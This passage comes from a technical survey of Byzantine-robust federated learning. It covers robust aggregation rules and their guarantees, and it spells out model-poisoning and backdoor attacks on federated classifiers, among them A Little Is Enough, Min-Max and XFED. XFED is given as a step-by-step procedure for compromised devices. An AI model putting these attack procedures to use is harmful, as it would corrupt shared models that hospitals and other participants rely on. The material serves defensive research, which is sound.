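*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proposed this rule, with the previous round's result as a natural choice of *v*. With *v* = 0, the rule is norm clipping. In the six-client example, a limit of 0.5 around *v* = 0 also shortens all the honest updates and gives 0.33, while the same limit around *v* = 1.0 gives 0.91.

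Past rounds matter because noise can hide an attack within a single round. Each client normally computes its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, from a small random batch of data, so gradients differ even between clients with identical data distributions. An attacker can hide a small, constant bias within those differences, and the bias adds up over many rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any method that does not track clients from one round to the next keeps an error of at least the order of δσ²/μ on some problems, however long it trains. Here δ is the malicious share of clients, σ² the variance of the noise and μ a measure of how sharply the loss curves. The result applies to the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan and the geometric median, even with IID data.

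Their remedy is worker momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its gradients, *m<sub>t</sub>* = β*m*<sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − β)*g<sub>t</sub>*, instead of its latest gradient. With β = 0.9, noise that is independent from round to round falls to about a nineteenth of its original variance, while a constant bias keeps its full size and so becomes easier for the aggregation rule to exclude.

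The proof requires the same clients to be malicious throughout. If a different group can turn malicious each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm. Momentum also requires clients to return, because each one builds up a running average across rounds. A bank that takes part in every round can do this, but a phone that the server selects only once cannot.

### What the theorems promise

Early guarantees assumed IID data. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied the median and trimmed mean with *N* records per client and a malicious share α. For strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum, the trimmed mean finds the best parameters to within an error of the order of

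$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

The first term is the error caused by malicious clients, and the second is ordinary sampling error. The two terms are equal when there are 100 clients with 10,000 records each and 10% of the clients are malicious. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The median adds a term of 1/*N*. The guarantee is weaker for neural networks, which are not strongly convex.

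The error of the trimmed mean and the median can also depend on the number of parameters, *d*. The trimmed-mean result requires each parameter's gradient to have few extreme values, and the median result limits how skewed the gradient's distribution can be. If we assume only that the variance is bounded in every direction, the error of both rules can grow with √*d*, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). For a network with 1.6 million parameters, √*d* is about 1,265.

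Krum's original proof requires the honest gradients' noise to be small compared with the gradient. With 20 clients, four of them malicious, the typical length of the noise must be below about a tenth of the gradient's length. The gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so the condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that the model reaches a region where the loss is nearly flat.

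Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a common measure for comparing the rules. A rule *F* has robustness coefficient κ if, for every group *S* of *n* − *f* clients that might be the honest ones,

$$\lVert F(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n)-\bar\Delta_S\rVert^2\le\frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert\Delta_i-\bar\Delta_S\rVert^2$$

In other words, the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is at most κ times the variance among honest updates. If every client sends its full gradient each round, then after *T* rounds the method finds parameters *w* at which

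$$\lVert\nabla L_H(w)\rVert^2\le4\kappa G^2+\frac{C}{T}$$

*L<sub>H</sub>* is the average loss of the honest clients, and *G*² bounds the variance among their gradients. *C* depends on the loss function and the starting point. More training shrinks the second term but not the first.

The table lists proven upper bounds on κ. The bounds for the trimmed mean and geometric median come from formulas in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025), and those for Krum and Multi-Krum (with *m* = *n* − *f*) come from Bareilles and colleagues.

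| Malicious share | Lowest κ possible for any rule | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | Krum | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 10.2 | 12.3 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 36 | 17.3 | 17.5 | 36 |

A rule with a lower upper bound is not necessarily better, because a rule's true coefficient may be well below its upper bound. Bareilles and colleagues also proved lower bounds for two of the rules. With ten malicious clients among 100, the coefficient is at least 1.2 for Krum and at least 0.5 for Multi-Krum. Krum's coefficient stays near 1 even when very few clients are malicious, because Krum uses a single client's update, which is a poor estimate of the average.

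The operator has to choose *f* without knowing how many clients are malicious. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that a rule configured for more malicious clients than are present keeps the same coefficient κ. However, choosing a higher *f* weakens the best possible guarantee, because the lowest possible κ rises with *f*. If *f* is lower than the actual number of malicious clients, the guarantee no longer applies.

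Cambus and Milentijević (2026), in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, offer a different kind of guarantee that holds for any data distribution and any attack. It requires a rule's output to stay within the smallest ball that encloses the honest updates, or within that ball enlarged by a constant factor. Their best rule needs a factor of less than √2, and they also prove bounds for the geometric median. The guarantee rules out results far outside the range of the honest updates, but when honest clients differ widely, the ball is large and an attacker can still shift the output substantially within it.

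None of these theorems rules out a backdoor, because they concern the average loss on honest clients' data, which barely changes if the model misclassifies a few rare inputs. Most also assume that clients send a gradient or momentum after each training step, whereas clients in federated averaging train for several passes before sending an update. Zhang and colleagues note that in practice the rules stop crude attacks such as random noise and reversed updates. Later attacks imitate honest updates closely enough to get past them.

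### What the rules cost honest clients with unusual data

If an odd number of honest clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability, the true average is close to zero, but Krum and the coordinate-wise median return +1 or −1 however many clients there are. Skewed data cause a similar problem. Karimireddy and colleagues give a distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, and adding more clients does not close that gap.

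The same researchers tested this in a second paper, *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), with 20 honest clients and no attacker. They used handwritten digits and made each digit rarer than the one before. The table shows the global model's accuracy.

| Rule | IID clients | Non-IID clients |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
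| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The lower scores correspond to a model that has learned only the two or three most common digits. Clients that held the rare digits sent updates unlike the majority's, and the rules ignored them. In a hospital federation, the children's hospital could likewise contribute to every round and receive a model that had learned little from its patients. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of distance-based rules in general, saying that they may exclude many clients and leave a less representative model.

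An attacker can exploit this bias without sending abnormal updates. If all the malicious clients copy one honest client's update, that client's data looks more typical than it is, and no filter can distinguish the copies from the original.

### Mixing updates before aggregation

Bucketing makes updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of *s*, averages each bucket, and applies the rule to the averages. In the six-client example with *s* = 2, the buckets might be (0.7, 1.2), (0.9, 1.15) and (1.0, −10). Their averages are 0.95, 1.025 and −4.5, and the median is 0.95.

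Bucketing divides the variance among honest inputs by *s*, but one malicious update corrupts its bucket's average, so the malicious share can rise by a factor of *s*. In the example, it rises from a sixth to a third. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that combining bucketing with an aggregation rule works if the malicious share after bucketing stays below a quarter for Krum, or below half for the median and geometric median. The guarantee holds on average over random shuffles, so the result of an unlucky shuffle can be worse.

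Allouah and colleagues avoid the shuffle with nearest neighbor mixing. The server replaces each update with the average of its *n* − *f* nearest updates, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. In the example, every honest update becomes 0.99 and the malicious one becomes −1.25, so the median is 0.99. If the rule had coefficient κ on its own, the combination has a coefficient of at most

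$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$$

This bound shrinks towards zero as the share of malicious clients does, unlike Krum's coefficient alone. The mixing itself takes about as much computation as Krum. On very uneven digit data with four malicious clients among 17, the worst accuracy across five attacks was 70–79% with this mixing and 36–43% with bucketing, depending on the rule. Training without attackers reached 98%.

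### The error that non-IID data leave behind

Suppose ten hospitals send updates to one parameter. Nine send 0, and the tenth, a children's hospital, sends 1. If the children's hospital is malicious, the average of the honest updates is 0. If it is honest and one of the other nine is a malicious client that sends 0 to match the others, the average of the honest updates is 1/9. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so its rule must return the same answer, which is wrong in at least one of them.

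This also explains the lowest possible κ. In the first world the honest updates are identical, so a robust rule has to return exactly 0. In the second world, returning 0 gives a squared error of 1/81, while the honest updates have a variance of 8/81. The ratio is 1/8, which equals *f*/(*n* − 2*f*) for one malicious client among ten.

Momentum cannot resolve the ambiguity, because the children's hospital sends unusual updates every round for the same reason. In the worst case, any algorithm that trains one shared model is left with a squared gradient of at least order (*f*/*n*)*G*². The trimmed mean achieves this order when the malicious share is clearly below half, and the other standard rules achieve it when combined with nearest neighbor mixing. A better rule can therefore improve only the constant factor.

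Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, give the most detailed account of this floor. They let the variance among honest gradients be as large as *G*² + *B*²‖∇*L<sub>H</sub>*‖², so that clients may disagree more while the overall gradient is still large. With momentum, the remaining error is of the order of

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

Without momentum, noise adds a similar term with σ² in place of *G*². The guarantee requires κ*B*² to be below 1. For Krum with 20% malicious clients, κ is 7.8, so *B*² would have to be under about 0.13, which leaves little room for clients to differ. Ruan and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, using a specially constructed worst-case rule, so a particular rule such as the trimmed mean may do better. In their experiments on digits, momentum closed nearly the whole gap to plain averaging when the data were similar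 but noisy, but a gap remained when the data were very uneven, even without an attacker.

The error floor disappears if *G* = 0, which means the same parameters are best for every honest client. This can happen when a model is large enough to fit all the clients' data. Another way to avoid the floor is to let clients have different models. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026), clients share the layers that extract features from the input, and each trains its own final layer. As the shared layers improve, the honest clients' gradients for them become more alike, so the usual non-IID error no longer limits the result. The proof still requires fewer than half the clients to be malicious. The method suits hospitals that can each keep their own final layer, but not an operator that has to release one model to everyone.

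## Attacks designed to pass as ordinary updates

Robust rules defeat a client that sends −10 because −10 is far from every other update. An attacker who knows roughly what honest clients will send can avoid this by choosing a value within their range. In the six-client example, the honest updates of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.15 and 1.2 have a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.18. Suppose the malicious client sends 0.81, one standard deviation below the mean. Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its three nearest neighbors, then returns the update with the lowest score. The malicious update scores 0.0121 + 0.0081 + 0.0361 = 0.0563, and the best honest update, 0.9, scores 0.0581. The server therefore uses the malicious update as its result, whereas plain averaging would have given 0.96, which is closer to the honest mean.

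An error of 0.18 is small when honest clients agree on a move of about 1, but late in training honest updates shrink towards zero while still differing from one another. If we subtract 0.9 from every number in the example, the honest mean becomes 0.09 and the malicious update becomes −0.09. The distances between updates stay the same, so Krum still chooses the malicious update, and the parameter now moves in the wrong direction. The theorems on robust rules limit the distance between the server's result and the honest average, but that limit prevents harm only when it is small compared with the honest average.

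Small errors also add up. If an attack shifts a parameter by 0.01 each round, in a random direction each time, the total shift after 400 rounds is typically about 0.2. If the direction is always the same, the total is 4, minus whatever honest training corrects.

### A Little Is Enough

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, applied such a shift to every parameter at once. The malicious clients estimate the mean μ<sub>j</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>j</sub> of the honest values for each parameter *j*, and all of them send

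$$\Delta_{a,j}=\mu_j-z\,\sigma_j$$

The size of *z* comes from a head count. To control the median, the malicious clients need a majority together with the honest clients whose values lie even further out. With *n* clients, *f* of them malicious, they need *s* = ⌊*n*/2 + 1⌋ − *f* such honest clients. If honest values follow a normal distribution, the largest usable *z* satisfies

$$\phi(z)=\frac{n-f-s}{n-f}$$

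where φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above the mean. With 50 clients and 10 attackers, *s* is 16 and the right side is 24/40 = 0.6, which gives a *z* of about 0.25.

| Malicious clients among 50 | Honest clients needed further out | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.84 |
| 24 | 2 | 1.43 |

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) states the formula this way. The February 2019 preprint divides by all *n* clients instead of the honest ones, which gives larger shifts of 0.47 for 10 attackers and 1.17 for 20. For one attacker among six, the correct formula gives a negative *z*, which means the attacker cannot take over the median, as in the opening example, where the median stays at 0.95.

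Krum is easier to fool because a malicious update can be closer to the honest updates than they are to each other. Suppose a model has *d* parameters and honest values vary independently with standard deviation σ in each. Two honest updates are then typically σ√(2*d*) apart, while the malicious update is σ√((1 + *z*²)*d*) from an honest one, which is a smaller distance for any *z* below 1. If several malicious clients send the same update, the distance between their updates is zero, which lowers their scores further.

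An attacker can instead concentrate all of the permitted deviation in one parameter. In a model with a million parameters, an update that equals the honest mean except for a shift of 1,000σ in a single parameter is no further from an honest update than honest updates are from each other. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) therefore argued that a proof of convergence is not enough, since an attacker can make training converge to a useless model. The paper's rule, Bulyan, blocks this attack but not small shifts spread over all parameters.

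Baruch and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 51 clients. In the convergence test, about 20% of clients were malicious and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. In the backdoor test, 24% were malicious and trained a backdoor triggered by a pixel pattern, keeping every parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. The model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack, and the table shows accuracy losses relative to that figure.

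| Rule | Accuracy lost in convergence test | Backdoor attack success rate | Clean accuracy with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 28% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean (values nearest the median) | 45% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% | 52.5% |

Plain averaging did best because it dilutes a small shift with the honest majority's updates, while the robust rules discard some of them. But a single oversized update defeats averaging. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the server's rule could have one client send an oversized update and the rest send the small shift.

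The shift of one standard deviation was much larger than the limit of about 0.28 that the formula gives for 20% attackers. An attacker who stays within that limit can be fairly sure of controlling the median, but the experiments show that larger shifts can do damage without that assurance. *FedSECA* (2024) likewise found the calculated *z* ineffective in a test modeled on a small federation of organizations, and set it by hand to slightly more than 1.

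The attacker does not need to see honest updates if the data are IID. The malicious clients can train honestly on their own data and use the results to estimate the mean and standard deviation of honest updates, if there are enough of these clients to be representative. A reviewer of the NeurIPS submission of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) objected that the paper did not say whether the malicious clients in its experiments used only their own data.

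### Reversing the average

The late-training example, with a malicious value of −0.09 against an honest average of 0.09, is inner-product manipulation, which *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) introduced. The inner product of two vectors is positive when they point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. If the server's result has a negative inner product with the true direction of improvement, training stops reducing the loss, even when the two are close together. To cause this, every malicious client sends the honest average multiplied by −ε.

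The attacker's best ε depends on the aggregation rule. A large ε works against the median because it puts all the malicious values on one side, which moves the median to the edge of the honest range. If the honest updates are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and the malicious ones are −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, although the honest mean is +0.1. Krum rejects values that far away, which is why it withstood the long reversed vectors that Blanchard and colleagues tested it against. Against Krum, the attacker chooses a small ε so that the malicious updates form a tight cluster close to the honest ones.

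In the experiments, 25 clients trained on CIFAR-10. Of these, 12 were malicious when updates were combined with the median, and 11 when they were combined with Krum. Training failed under both rules. With the median, it made no progress even at an ε of zero, where the malicious clients sent only zeros. Under plain averaging, 11 attackers with an ε of 0.1 would leave (14 − 1.1)/25, or about 52%, of the honest average, so training would slow but continue in the right direction. Krum instead keeps the reversed update and discards the honest ones.

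This attack assumes that the attacker knows all the honest updates, and nearly half the clients were malicious. *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) names the need for so many malicious clients as one of the attack's main drawbacks.

Momentum and centered clipping weaken both attacks. Özfatura and colleagues designed an attack against this defense. Their malicious clients use the same reference point as centered clipping, the previous round's result, and perturb their updates at right angles to it. The attack lowered test accuracy by up to 33% under centered clipping and other robust rules. The attacker does not need to know which rule the server uses, but must know the learning rate and know the honest clients' data well enough to compute their momentum.

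### Copying an honest client

In what Karimireddy and colleagues call the mimic attack, malicious clients copy one honest client's update. They tested it on handwritten digits with 25 clients, 5 of them malicious and copying the same client in every round. With IID data, accuracy stayed above 90% under every aggregation rule tested. With non-IID data, accuracy fell to 37% with Krum, 64% with the coordinate-wise median and 79% with the geometric median, but was 93% with averaging and 92% with centered clipping.

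The attacker needs to see only one honest client's updates, but it must see them every round. It could presumably do about as well by training one of its own clients honestly and having the others copy that client's updates. The attack depends entirely on differences between clients, so it is a far greater threat to a federation of hospitals with dissimilar data than to one whose members hold similar data.

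### Optimizing against the server's rule

In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) describe an attacker who solves an optimization problem in each round. The attacker works out which way the global model would move without an attack, then looks for malicious updates that push it as far as possible in the opposite direction after the server applies its aggregation rule. When that rule is Krum, the attacker moves a malicious update as far as possible while making sure Krum still selects it.

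In the six-client example, the attacker can send a value almost as low as 0.80 and Krum will still return it. Below that, Krum returns an honest update. If a second malicious client sends the same value as the first, and the server sets Krum to tolerate two attackers, the pair can go as low as 0.70, the lowest honest value.

Fang and colleagues distinguish two levels of knowledge about the honest clients. With full knowledge, the attacker sees every client's data and local model. The researchers consider this rarely realistic and use it to estimate the worst case. With partial knowledge, the attacker sees only the data and models of the clients it controls and has to estimate the rest from them. An attacker that doesn't know the aggregation rule can design its updates for one rule and hope they also work against another. Such updates worked against other rules to varying degrees.

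The attack raised the error rate of a neural network trained on handwritten digits under Krum from 11% to 75%. Poisoning the compromised clients' training data had limited success against the same robust rules. These results are consistent with the theorems for the trimmed mean and median, which bound the error only up to a constant factor. The theorems would still hold if the bound were a hundred times larger, and a bound that large could allow a useless model.

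Min-Max and Min-Sum, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr introduced in 2021, need no knowledge of the rule. The attacker starts from the honest average and moves away from it in a harmful direction *p*, such as the reverse of the average:

$$\Delta_a=\bar\Delta+\gamma p$$

As Zhang and colleagues summarize it, Min-Max uses the largest γ that keeps the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum instead limits the sum of squared distances from the malicious update to all honest updates, which may not exceed the largest such sum for an honest update. In the example, both limits allow a value of 0.70.

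If a lone attacker sends 0.70, Krum rejects it and returns 1.0. An attack tailored to the rule can therefore succeed where a general one fails, even with a smaller shift. The attacker needs all the honest updates to compute either limit exactly, but it can approximate the limit using honest updates computed on the clients it controls.

### Fake clients and a constant direction

The attacks described so far need information about honest updates and usually require compromised clients to coordinate. Two later attacks use fake clients, so the attacker does not have to break into real devices. The fake clients need only the global model that the server sends them. In MPAF (Cao and Gong, 2022), the attacker registers fake clients, for example on emulators, and has them pull the global model towards a chosen model with low accuracy. In PoisonedFL (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2025), the fake clients push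 each parameter in a direction fixed at the start. This lets the errors add up over the rounds, whereas an attack that recalculates its direction each round can partly undo its own earlier work.

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, object that a server can verify its clients and turn fake ones away. Their attack uses real compromised devices that never communicate with each other. Someone could infect the devices with the same malware, after which each one works alone:

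1. The device trains honestly on its own data.
2. It records how much each parameter of the global model has changed from round to round, and computes the median change and the median deviation from it.
3. It adds four times the deviation to the median for each parameter, and takes the length of the resulting vector as its step size μ.
4. It pushes its honest result in the opposite direction by μ and sends that to the server.

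The method assumes that, after enough rounds, successive global models differ by about as much as honest clients' updates differ from one another. The attacker therefore doesn't need to see honest updates, know the aggregation rule or communicate with other attackers. The attacker does need a history of global models, which a hospital in a consortium would have but a phone that the server selects only once would not.

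The table shows how far each attack lowered accuracy on handwritten digits, in percentage points, with 20% malicious or fake clients. FLAME and FLTrust screen updates before combining them. FLTrust does this with a small trusted dataset that the server holds.

| Rule or defense | Accuracy without attack | A Little Is Enough | Fang | Min-Max | MPAF | PoisonedFL | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
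| Averaging | 95.0% | 5.0 | 85.2 | 17.7 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 81.4 |
| Median | 94.6% | 8.0 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 5.2 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% | 6.9 | 21.3 | 13.6 | 5.6 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6% | 7.7 | 11.9 | 9.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 12.5 |
| FLAME | 93.3% | 11.3 | not tested | 34.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 79.2 |
| FLTrust | 95.5% | 7.4 | not tested | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Mouri and colleagues conclude that XFED outperforms existing attacks in almost all cases. Against the classical rules in this table, its advantage is small or absent, and Fang and colleagues' attack did more damage under the median and the trimmed mean. In that attack, however, the attacker knew the rule and the updates of all compromised clients. XFED's large lead comes from its results against FLAME and similar defenses, several of which already failed with 5% malicious clients. Results were similar in a simulated federation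 of 50,000 phones, where the server selected 500 clients per round.

### Following the edge of the accepted region

The most recent design, from *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026), builds on the observation that every defense accepts some region of updates and rejects or weakens the rest. The attacker uses the previous global update as the center of that region. Against defenses that discard outliers, the attacker searches for an update that points in nearly the same direction as the center but lies at least a set distance away. Against defenses that gradually lower an update's weight, the attacker models the weight with an S-shaped curve and chooses an update partway along it. The attacker then flips the signs of some parameters and repeats the procedure every round as the region moves.

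The attacker needs the last global update and the honest results of its own clients. It doesn't need to see other clients' updates, but it has to know or guess which type of defense the server uses, because the method differs for each type.

Zhao and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients over 2,000 rounds, with the server sampling a tenth of the clients each round. The table gives the global model's error rate. Each dataset has ten classes, so a 90% error rate is no better than guessing.

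| Rule or defense | Digits, Min-Max | Digits, boundary attack | CIFAR-10, Min-Max | CIFAR-10, boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 5% | 72% | 52% | 90% |
| Median | 5% | 38% | 11% | 84% |
| Trimmed mean | 5% | 69% | 72% | 90% |
| Geometric median | 4% | 88% | 84% | 90% |
| Bulyan | 4% | 72% | 85% | 90% |
| Multi-Krum | 5% | 14% | 90% | 46% |
| FLAME | 1% | 2% | 15% | 18% |

The boundary attack ruined digit models that Min-Max barely affected, but Min-Max did more damage to CIFAR-10 models aggregated with Multi-Krum. Zhao and colleagues say only that less than half of the clients were malicious, so an operator cannot tell how many clients an attacker would have to compromise to cause this damage.

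The two sets of experiments also gave different results for FLAME. On handwritten digits, Min-Max lowered its accuracy by 34 points in Mouri and colleagues' test but left it with an error of about 1% in Zhao and colleagues' test. Mouri and colleagues included all clients in every round, while Zhao and colleagues sampled them, which makes the number of attackers vary from round to round. Either this difference or the unstated share of malicious clients could explain the gap.

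## Screening updates, and updates the server cannot see

Screening methods examine each update and discard or down-weight suspicious ones before averaging, whereas a robust aggregation rule applies the same formula to whatever updates arrive. A screening method may rely on a clean dataset, a few trusted clients, some early rounds without an attack, or an assumption about how attackers behave, and it fails when what it relies on is missing or wrong. Nearly all of these methods also need to see individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server.

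### FLTrust and its trusted dataset

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small dataset of its own, the root dataset, which people have collected and checked by hand. In each round the server trains on this data and obtains its own update, Δ<sub>0</sub>. It scores each client by the cosine of the angle between the client's update and its own, and replaces negative scores with zero:

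$$TS_i=\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\langle\Delta_i,\Delta_0\rangle}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}\Big)$$

The server then rescales every update to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by score:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\,\Delta_i$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0).

| Client | Update sent | Score | Update after rescaling |
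|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Honest | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Malicious, reversed | (−100, 0) | 0 | No effect |
| Malicious, slanted | (6, 8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The result is about (0.75, 0.22), close to the average of the honest updates, (0.8, 0), whereas a plain average would give (−23.1, 2). The slanted update still has some effect because it points less than 90 degrees away from the server's update.

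The root dataset can be too small to train a good model and still be useful for judging clients. On handwritten digits, training on 100 root examples alone gave an error rate of 21%, while FLTrust reached 5% using the clients' updates. FLTrust leaves the server's own update out of the average because including it can make the method vulnerable to attack. When Cao and colleagues included it with a score of 1, an attack optimized against FLTrust raised the error rate to 94%, compared with 6% when they left it out.

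With 20% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, the same kind of optimized attack raised FLTrust's error rate from 18% to 20%. Across six datasets, scaled backdoor updates succeeded at most 3% of the time. A theorem bounds the error for any number of malicious clients, but it assumes that the loss is strongly convex and that root and client data come from the same distribution. The bound also grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to root examples, so it guarantees little for a network with a million parameters and 100 root examples.

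FLTrust did much worse in Zhang and colleagues' tests of their newer method, EnCAgg. With 10% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 81% to 56% under the A Little Is Enough attack and to 53% under Min-Max. With 60% malicious clients, it was about 20%. Cao and colleagues had reported that FLTrust withstood 60% malicious clients on digit recognition, but they did not test these two attacks. Updates that the attacks shift slightly away from the honest average probably still get a positive score from FLTrust.

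The operator must also be able to collect representative data. Google has employees type on Gboard to create such a dataset, according to Cao and colleagues. A hospital consortium would need records that represent every member. Otherwise, a children's hospital could receive low scores for honest updates.

### FoolsGold and DnC compare clients with each other

FoolsGold looks for clients whose updates are too alike. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) proposed it in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* to defend against Sybils, multiple fake identities controlled by one attacker. They trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of a different digit. One malicious client that labeled ones as sevens made the model misread 36% of ones. Two such clients raised this to 96%, because they outweighed the only honest client that held ones.

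Sybils pursue the same goal, so over many rounds their updates should point in similar directions. FoolsGold adds up each client's past updates, computes the cosine similarity between every pair of these sums, and lowers the weight of clients whose sums closely resemble another client's. A "pardoning" step reduces false positives. The server then rescales the weights so that the highest is 1. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that this rescaling assumes at least one client is honest.

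The server does not need to estimate the number of attackers, but every class must appear in at least one honest client's data. A lone attacker can escape the penalty for similar updates because no other client sends updates like its own. When client data is IID, honest clients send similar updates, so the server may reduce their weight.

DnC, short for divide-and-conquer, assumes that malicious updates cause most of the variation between clients. The server picks a random subset of parameters, subtracts the average update, and finds the direction *v* along which the updates vary most. Each client's outlier score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

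$$s_i=\big((\Delta_i-\bar\Delta)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The server removes the updates with the highest scores and averages the others. It needs an upper bound on the number of attackers to decide how many to remove. If the data are non-IID, the main direction of variation may instead separate one kind of honest client from another, and DnC then removes the wrong updates.

### Clusters, noise and certificates

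DeepSight estimates what kind of data each client trained on by comparing changes in the model's output layer and differences in its predictions. It then groups similar updates and removes groups with many suspicious members. The test for suspicion is based on the assumption that a backdoor attacker's training examples leave a narrower pattern in the output layer than ordinary data do. It can therefore miss an attacker with varied data or flag an honest client whose data are very uniform.

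FLAME clusters updates by direction and keeps the main cluster. It shortens any update longer than the median length, averages the updates, and adds random noise to the model to weaken any remaining backdoor. It relies on most clients being honest and sending updates that point in similar directions. It fails when malicious updates fall in the honest cluster, and XFED's attack defeated it on handwritten digits.

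In CRFL, the server clips the global model's parameters and adds noise in every round, without judging any client. At prediction time, CRFL makes many noisy copies of the model and takes a majority vote. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, CRFL certifies that a backdoor attack below a calculated size could not have changed that answer, but the certificate does not cover larger attacks.

Zhang and colleagues (not the EnCAgg group) benchmarked these methods on handwritten digits. The middle columns below show averages over eight attacks, most of them untargeted. The last two show averages over seven backdoor and label-flipping attacks, with IID and non-IID data combined.

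| Method | Accuracy, IID | Accuracy, non-IID | Attack success rate | Accuracy under those attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 73% | 52% | 77% | 90% |
| FLTrust | 94% | 90% | 19% | 94% |
| FoolsGold | 79% | 61% | 48% | 50% |
| DnC | 96% | 70% | 53% | 87% |
| DeepSight | 81% | 52% | 36% | 96% |
| FLAME | 90% | 63% | 22% | 95% |
| CRFL | 80% | 57% | 76% | 88% |

FLTrust had the best overall results, but its root data came from the same distribution as the clients' data, which is the most favorable condition for it. With non-IID data, every other method lost between 18 and 29 points. CRFL hardly reduced the attack success rate, presumably because the attacks were too large for its noise to absorb. FoolsGold had a lower attack success rate, but its models misclassified half of all ordinary digits.

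### GShield, EnCAgg and compression footprints

*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) relies on a trusted period instead of a trusted dataset. During the opening rounds, which are assumed to be free of attacks, the server measures how similar the clients' output-layer gradients are. It keeps the larger, denser of two clusters and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its similarity scores. In later rounds, it accepts a client with similarity *s<sub>i</sub>* only if |*s<sub>i</sub>* − μ|/σ is below a threshold.

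The tests used 50 clients with non-IID data, and 5% to 25% of the clients were malicious. The attackers only flipped labels, and started after 5, 10 or 15 clean rounds. With 25% malicious clients and five clean rounds, the model protected by GShield still recognized 92% of the attacked class on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, compared with 89% for the trimmed mean and 85% for FLAME. On one set of network traffic, the figure was 77% with GShield and below 1% with every other method. When the attack started after 15 clean rounds, GShield led FLAME by only 0.3 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST.

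An attacker who is present from the first round could distort the baseline. The experiments do not cover that case, or attackers who tailor their updates to fit the recorded range. GShield is faster than FLAME, however, taking 0.36 seconds for the clothing model compared with 1.86.

EnCAgg relies on at least two clients that the operator knows to be honest. The server projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most, and uses the distance between two trusted clients' updates to decide how close updates must be to belong to the same cluster. It then uses the trusted clients to identify the honest cluster. A small neural network generates artificial updates near the edge of that cluster, which help link honest outliers to it when the server clusters a second time. The server excludes the artificial updates from the average.

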